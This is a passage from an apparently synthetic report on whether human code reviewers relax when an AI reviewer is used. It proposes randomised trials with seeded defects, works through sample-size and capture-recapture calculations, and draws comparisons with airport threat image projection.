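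Net detection also gives every defect equal weight. Suppose 90 of the 100 defects are minor and 10 are severe, and the AI finds all the minor ones and none of the severe ones. Without the AI, human reviewers find half of each kind, leaving 45 minor defects and 5 severe ones. If they stop looking once the AI is added, all 10 severe defects remain. Net detection rises from 50% to 90%, but users are worse off if a severe defect does more than nine times as much harm as a minor one.

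An AI's misses can cluster in this way. GPT-4 overlooked the number converter's base-8 fault, which the researchers called a critical bug in their own review. In *AI Cannot Review What Humans Catch*, Yang, He and Zhou (2026) tested three AI reviewers on changes to the files that tell coding agents how to behave in a project. The AI reviewers raised only 1.3 to 3.9% of the 1,962 valid concerns in the benchmark. In one project, a maintainer had warned that a permission in such a file could help an attacker take control of the agent. Newer models were already available, but an AI that is very good at finding bugs in code may still be poor at judging instructions written in English.

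When people stop looking for defects themselves, the team also loses protection against a decline in the AI's detection rate. In the formula, each one-point fall in a lowers net detection by k − r points. If people keep every correct finding, they make up for half of any decline when they still catch half of the AI's misses, and for none of it when they have stopped looking. Suppose the team switches to an unfamiliar programming language and the AI's detection rate drops from 90% to 40%. Net detection would be 70% if people still reviewed carefully. If they had stopped looking, it would be 40%, lower than before the team had an AI reviewer. The team might also be slow to notice the drop, because nobody would be finding the defects that the AI now misses.

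The formula also assumes that reviewers' ability to find defects is fixed, although they learn how a system works partly by reading other people's changes. A developer who has not read the code in a year may find far fewer than half of its defects when the AI is unavailable.

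## Study designs that can detect relaxation

If reviewers relax, they find fewer of the defects that the AI reviewer misses. This is hard to measure because few companies know what their AI reviewer misses. Two studies from 2026 suggest that most of the easier measures, such as how long a review took or how confident the reviewer felt, are poor substitutes.

### Which measurements track detection

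In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues asked 36 programmers to complete six short Python tasks with an AI coding agent. In two of the tasks, the agent's code was wrong but passed the automated checks. In a billing task, for example, the code ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. The instructions warned that the checks covered only basic functions. Participants still failed to fix the defect in 43 of the 71 usable attempts at these tasks.

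In 34 of those 43 failures (79%), participants rated their confidence in the code at 4 or 5 out of 5. They were almost as confident when they had missed a defect as when they had fixed one, so reviewers' confidence ratings are a poor measure of what they caught.

Time on task was more informative. Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they caught the defect and 5.8 minutes where they missed it. But anyone who found a defect also had to fix it, so some of the extra five minutes went to the fix.

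Activity was a weaker guide. In 65 of the 71 tasks, participants did something beyond the required check, such as running the code or asking the agent to look again. This produced evidence that could have exposed the defect in only 35 tasks, and in five of those the participants did not realise what the evidence meant. A company that counted test runs would therefore have overestimated how effective the checking was.

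Participants also rated how thoroughly they had checked the code. The sixteen people who caught one silent defect and missed another rated themselves 0.93 points higher, on a five-point scale, for the task where they caught the defect. But they gave the rating after the task, so finding a defect may have made them feel thorough.

Eye movements and heart measurements did not reliably distinguish the tasks. Across all participants, eyes stopped at fewer points per minute when people fixed the defect. Among the 16 people who caught one defect and missed one, eyes stopped at more points per minute when they fixed the defect.

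The study cannot show whether the automated checks made people less careful, because every task had them. Testing this would require giving some participants the same defective code without any checks. Also, the AI wrote the code rather than reviewing it.

*Same Scrutiny, More Time* (Khojah, Gomes de Oliveira Neto and colleagues, 2026) tracked the eyes of 32 software practitioners as they reviewed four short Python files. People had written all the code, but the researchers labelled some passages as AI-generated. Reviewers looked at a passage for longer when it was labelled, by as much as 60% for one 25-line passage. Many said they had reviewed the labelled code more thoroughly. However, closer reading usually shortens the jumps the eyes make, and the reviewers' jumps were about the same length with and without the label.

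Khojah and colleagues planted faults in the files but did not score whether reviewers found them, so it is unclear whether the extra time helped. The label also included the prompt that had supposedly produced the code. Fourteen reviewers used the prompt, and some of the extra time may have gone to comparing it with the code.

### A trial a company could run

A randomised trial that measures detection directly would be better. Meta's trials of AI-written fixes did not count defects, but they suggest that a large company could run a trial that does. Maddila and colleagues describe a permanent system for running randomised trials among tens of thousands of engineers, and Meta withdrew the first version of its fix-writing tool when reviews slowed down.

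The company would randomly assign code changes, or whole teams, to one of three arms:

| Arm | When the reviewer sees the AI's comments | What the reviewer's own findings show |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden | Never | How many of the AI's misses people find alone |
| Shown | Before starting | How many they find after reading the AI's comments |
| Delayed | After submitting a review | How many they find when they expect the AI's comments later |

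The AI has to review every change in all three arms so that the company knows which defects it missed in the hidden arm, where nobody sees its reviews. Relaxation, m − r, is the share of AI-missed defects that human reviewers catch in the hidden arm minus the share they catch in the shown arm. The delayed arm tests the order that Tufano and colleagues recommended but did not try.

Real defects are too rare, and often take too long to discover, so the company would also need seeded ones. It could plant a defect in a copy of a real change, run the AI on the copy, and use the copy in the trial if the AI does not report the defect. An AI reviewer's comments on the same code can vary between runs, so every arm should use the same saved review. A smaller number of seeded defects that the AI does report would show whether reviewers keep its correct comments.

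Some of the changes should have no known defect. Otherwise, as Gan and Gan (2026) point out in *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation*, a reviewer who rejected everything would seem to have perfect detection. Someone who does not know which arm a review came from should decide whether the review identifies the seeded defect. A vague request for more tests should not count.

Code authors should wait until the human review is finished before fixing what the AI found. If they fix it earlier in one arm than in another, reviewers in that arm will see cleaner code, and the low-prevalence effect alone could reduce detection.

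The company should record three other outcomes:

- **Time.** Time on the AI's comments should be separate from time on the rest of the code, because the total can hide a shorter search.
- **Review coverage.** If reviewers skip a change that contains a seeded defect, the defect should count as missed. An analysis of completed reviews alone would leave out the most extreme form of relaxation.
- **Escaped defects.** These are real faults that people discover after the change has merged. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* describes a proposal by Chan and colleagues for companies to examine such faults along with the human and automated review each one had received. Chan and colleagues acknowledge that the results arrive late. They are still a useful check on whether the seeded defects resemble real ones.

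Assigning individual changes takes far fewer people than assigning whole teams, because each reviewer works in every arm and the company can compare their reviews across arms. But working in one arm may change how someone reviews in another. Reviewers who skim because the AI usually helps may also skim when its comments are hidden, which would make relaxation look smaller than it is. Or they may take special care when the comments disappear, as regular helmet wearers did when they cycled without one, which would make relaxation look larger. Assigning whole teams avoids most of this, especially if the teams have not used an AI reviewer before.

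### How many reviews the trial needs

Suppose reviewers find 50% of the AI's misses in the hidden arm, and the company wants to be able to detect a fall to 40% in the shown arm. By the usual standards, the trial should have an 80% chance of detecting a real fall of that size and a 5% chance of a false alarm if there is no difference. If every review came from a different person, the number needed in each arm would be

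n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.5 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.6) / (0.5 − 0.4)² ≈ 385

The 1.96 comes from the 5% standard and the 0.84 from the 80% one. The middle term measures how much the results vary by chance, and the last term is the square of the difference the company wants to detect.

In practice each person does several reviews, and a careful reviewer tends to be careful in all of them. Ten reviews by one person therefore provide less information than ten reviews by ten people. The standard correction multiplies n by 1 + (b − 1)ρ, where b is the number of seeded reviews per person and ρ is the correlation between two reviews by the same person. If ρ is 0.1, which is only a guess, and each person stays in one arm, the trial needs:

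| Seeded reviews per person | Reviews per arm | People per arm |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 385 | 385 |
| 5 | 539 | 108 |
| 10 | 732 | 74 |
| 20 | 1,117 | 56 |

Each additional review per person helps less than the one before. With this correlation, the trial needs at least 39 people per arm, no matter how many reviews each person does.

Comparing the hidden and shown arms with ten seeded reviews per person would therefore take 148 people. If each person instead did ten seeded reviews in both arms, about 35 people would be enough, provided habits do not carry over between arms and the AI affects everyone to a similar degree. A trial of this size would still have a margin of error of about 7 percentage points, so finding no difference would not rule out a small amount of relaxation.

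Reusing the same defects causes a similar problem. *We Fixed the Scorer First, and Cluster Correction Killed Our Own Planted-Defect Result* (Kwon, 2026) compared versions of an AI review system by running each three times on eight cases. One version found the planted defect in 22 of 24 runs and another in 14 of 24. Treating the runs as independent gave a p-value of 0.017, but allowing for the repeated cases raised it to 0.0625, so the difference was no longer statistically significant.

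Human results can depend just as heavily on the choice of defects. In the study by Dissanayake and colleagues, participants fixed the silent defect 8% of the time in one task and 75% of the time in another. A trial should use many different defects and include each one in every arm.

Measuring detection rates with seeded defects would also take a while. If a reviewer does ten reviews a week and one in 20 contains a seeded defect, ten seeded reviews take 20 weeks. Seeding more of the reviews would speed this up, but reviewers would get used to finding defects, and their detection rate might no longer resemble the rate in ordinary work.

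### Fake weapons in airport luggage

Airports have used seeding for years. Security officers search X-ray images of bags for weapons and bombs, which they almost never see. A system called threat image projection adds pre-recorded images of such items to the X-rays of real passengers' bags and records whether the officer notices. It shows officers threats more often, gives them regular feedback, and measures their performance. Under EU rules, many airports require officers who fall below a minimum detection rate to take extra training and pass a test before they return to screening.

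*How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022) studied a European airport where officers caught 88% of the projected items. That figure probably overstates how many real weapons they would catch, because many of the projected images were unrealistic. When 51 officers rated 600 of the images, they judged 34% unrealistic. In some, the item seemed to pass through another object or lay at an odd angle. In others, it was somewhere no terrorist would put it, such as a gun on top of a small purse.

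Officers might learn to look for these flaws instead of weapons. Seeded code has the same weakness. A planted fault may not fit the author's style or the purpose of the change, and reviewers who spot a few may learn what planted faults look like.

Officers rated 65% of the images as unrealistic when the system placed the fake item among loose belongings in a tray, but only 8% when it placed the item inside a bag. Software teams could similarly plant faults in complex code, where a mistake is plausible, though Riz à Porta and colleagues recommend keeping some easy locations so that officers do not stop looking there.

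A flawed test can still be good enough for comparisons. Officers who catch more projected items also do better on a separate certification test, so the system seems to rank people fairly well even if it exaggerates everyone's detection rate. A trial of AI review mainly has to measure the difference between arms, and flaws in the seeded defects affect all the arms. But the trial could still miss relaxation if the defects are so obvious that even an inattentive reviewer finds them.

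### Estimating the defects that nobody found

Seeding shows how well people find planted defects, but not how many real ones remain. Software researchers estimate that number with capture-recapture, a method borrowed from biologists, who use it to count animals. A biologist catches some fish, marks them and lets them go, then catches a second batch. If many of the fish in the second batch are marked, the lake probably contains few fish.

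With two reviewers, the basic estimate is

total defects = (defects A found × defects B found) / defects both found

Suppose a person finds 50 defects and an AI finds 40, including 20 that the person also found. The AI found 40% of the person's defects, so it probably found about 40% of all the defects, which makes the total about 100. Together they found 70 different defects, so about 30 remain.

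This works only if the two reviewers are independent. Suppose the person reads the AI's comments and adds the 20 defects that only the AI found to the review. The person's list now has 70 defects, including all 40 of the AI's. The formula gives a total of 70 × 40 / 40 = 70, which implies that no defects remain. Whenever a reviewer includes everything the AI found, the formula will imply that none remain, no matter how many defects both missed.

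Jones, Hickman and colleagues (2014), in *Recapture or Precapture?*, describe this problem in health research, where people referred from one service to another appear on both lists. They compare counting these "precaptured" people to setting aside some fish from the first net and counting them in the second catch. Complicated models do not necessarily solve the problem. When Jones and colleagues applied the method to problem drug users in England, four models fitted the data equally well but gave totals from 288,000 to 927,000.

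The estimate can also be too high if the company counts only the comments developers wrote themselves. Developers often leave out a comment because the AI has already made it, so the two lists will overlap too little. *Performance of French medico-administrative databases in epidemiology of infectious diseases* describes both kinds of bias and strongly recommends at least three sources, because two are not enough to show whether they depend on each other.

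Hiding the AI's comments stops them from directly influencing the developers, but the two sets of findings are still not independent, because some defects are hard for everyone to find. In the earlier example, half the defects are easy and half are hard. The developers find 50 of 100, the AI finds 42, and about 29 are on both lists, so the formula gives a total of roughly 71. Together they found about 63 different defects, so the company would think that 8 or 9 remained when the real number was 37.

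Studies disagree somewhat about whether capture-recapture is useful with only two reviewers. *Quantitative evaluation of capture-recapture models to control software inspections* found that no model was accurate enough with fewer than four reviewers, and that the estimates were substantially too low. El-Emam and Laitenberger (1999), in *Evaluating Capture-Recapture Models with Two Inspectors*, were more positive. They simulated 48 kinds of inspection, 1,000 times each, and found that Chapman's version of the formula, which corrects a bias in small samples, was better than the usual practice of never inspecting anything twice.

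These results are compatible because El-Emam and Laitenberger judged the method mainly by whether it led to the right decision about a second inspection, and a very inaccurate estimate can still fall on the right side of the threshold for that decision. *Estimating the number of undetected software errors via the correlated capture–recapture model* (Chun, 2006) develops a version that allows for correlated reviewers and reports that it outperformed traditional models in a numerical analysis.

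In the company's trial, capture-recapture could give a rough minimum for the number of real defects left in the hidden arm. But comparing its estimates for the hidden and shown arms could not measure relaxation, because showing the AI's comments directly changes the overlap between reviewers' findings.

### Rolling out the AI in stages

Some effects may take too long to appear in a trial of a few months. Gan and Gan worry that reviewers lose skill when an automated checker leaves them little to practise on. In their mathematical model, an organisation with a very good checker detects 99.3% of errors while the checker works and 21.5% when it first fails. With a weaker checker, the figures are 86.8% and 75.0%. These numbers come from assumptions about training costs and how fast people forget, not from measurements of real reviewers.

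Gan and Gan propose a field study in which teams receive the checker in a random order until all of them have it. The researchers would test everyone's skill beforehand. During the rollout, they would record how much reviewing practice and training people get, and regularly test them on new cases with the checker switched off. At any point in the rollout, they could compare teams that have the checker with teams still waiting for it.

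The random order makes this design stronger than those behind most of the existing evidence. In the study of Copilot's reviewer, maintainers mostly chose when to start, and the Polish study of colonoscopy had no comparison group. The analysis still has to adjust for the date, because more teams have the checker as time passes and other working practices may also be changing. Gan and Gan also suggest giving extra training to some teams, chosen at random, to test whether it prevents a loss of skill.

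Once every team has the AI reviewer, there are no teams without it left for comparison. A rollout that takes one year therefore cannot show the effect of using an AI reviewer for three years. A company could extend the comparison by making some teams wait longer, but those teams might object or start using AI tools on their own.

The tests also need to be large. Gan and Gan score them with d′, a standard measure that combines detection with false alarms:

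d′ = z(detection rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

Here z converts a rate into a number of standard deviations. A reviewer who finds 50% of defects and wrongly objects to 5% of sound changes has a d′ of 0 − (−1.645), or about 1.6. With 100 defective changes and 100 sound ones, the standard error is about 0.25. At the same false-alarm rate, that much error means the true detection rate could be anywhere from about 31% to 69%. Researchers would have to combine results from many reviewers to notice a gradual decline.

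A test with the AI switched off measures skill, but people can keep their skill and still read carelessly when the AI is on. The company should therefore also test people with the AI switched on, using defects that the AI misses.

Gan and Gan suggest another way to look for overreliance. If people and the checker provide independent evidence and people use all of it, then

d′² with the checker = d′² of people alone + d′² of the checker alone

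If people score lower than this with the checker, they may be deferring to it, or they and the checker may be detecting the same defects. The company would still need results for individual defects to tell which.

### When the trial changes behaviour

Reviewers who know about seeded defects may look harder than usual. In the study by Dissanayake and colleagues, participants fixed 28% of the silent defects in the first round, saw their results, and then fixed 51% in the second. One participant said the feedback had suggested that "there might be a trap in the questions". Practice may also have helped participants fix more defects in the second round.

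The extra care may not last. After seeing the agent's code visibly fail, participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects when the defect came in the next task, but only 1 of 11 when a task with correct code came in between. Only six people contributed to the second figure, so this is weak evidence. Still, a company that reveals each seeded defect as soon as someone misses it would be training its reviewers as well as testing them. Airports want that training effect, but a trial should withhold the results until the end, or at least give the same feedback in every arm.

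A trial can underestimate relaxation even when reviewers in every arm are equally aware of it. If that awareness makes everyone read with unusual care, the AI has less chance to make them careless. *Comprehension Audits* cites an experiment by Mosier and colleagues in which people who felt accountable for their decisions checked more and deferred less to automation. Seeding errors rarely, over many months, should make the trial less noticeable.

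A long trial can also show how reviewers' behavior changes as the AI becomes familiar. They may relax only after months of good results, or lose interest in an AI that excited them at first. The company should report detection rates for each month, because an average over the whole trial could hide either pattern. It should also keep the same version of the AI throughout, or record every update, since a better version changes both what the AI misses and how much reviewers trust it.

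Authors who know that an AI will check their code may also test it less or submit it in smaller pieces. Assigning each change to an arm only after its author has submitted it keeps this behaviour the same across arms. That is impossible when whole teams are assigned, but the seeded defects at least stay the same. The company could plant them in a fixed set of changes of similar size, so that a fall in detection is not just due to larger submissions.

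### Planting faults safely

Unlike a projected image of a gun, a seeded defect is working code that could reach users if a reviewer approves it. The company should keep a list of every seeded defect and have its systems block any change containing one from merging, whatever the reviewer decides. Someone outside the trial should restore the original code and check that it works. Seeded security holes are especially risky because an attacker who obtained the list could exploit any that were merged by mistake.

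Hiding the AI's comments is also risky because some will identify real, serious bugs. An engineer outside the team could read the hidden comments and step in if one describes a severe bug. Reviewers should know about this arrangement, but it may make them slightly less careful in the hidden arm, which would cause the study to underestimate relaxation. Alternatively, the study could limit the hidden arm to changes where a bug would do little harm, but then the results may not apply to the code that matters most.

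The company should tell its staff beforehand that some reviews will contain planted faults, without saying which, and tell them who will see the results. Reviewers who expect the results to affect their pay have good reason to hunt for planted faults and neglect the rest of the job. Authors need some protection too, because a colleague may think less of them for a mistake the researchers planted.

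The safest version uses copies of old changes in a separate review exercise, where nothing can merge. Reviewers would know that it was a test and that no user depended on their reviews, so the exercise would measure how well they can review rather than how carefully they normally do.
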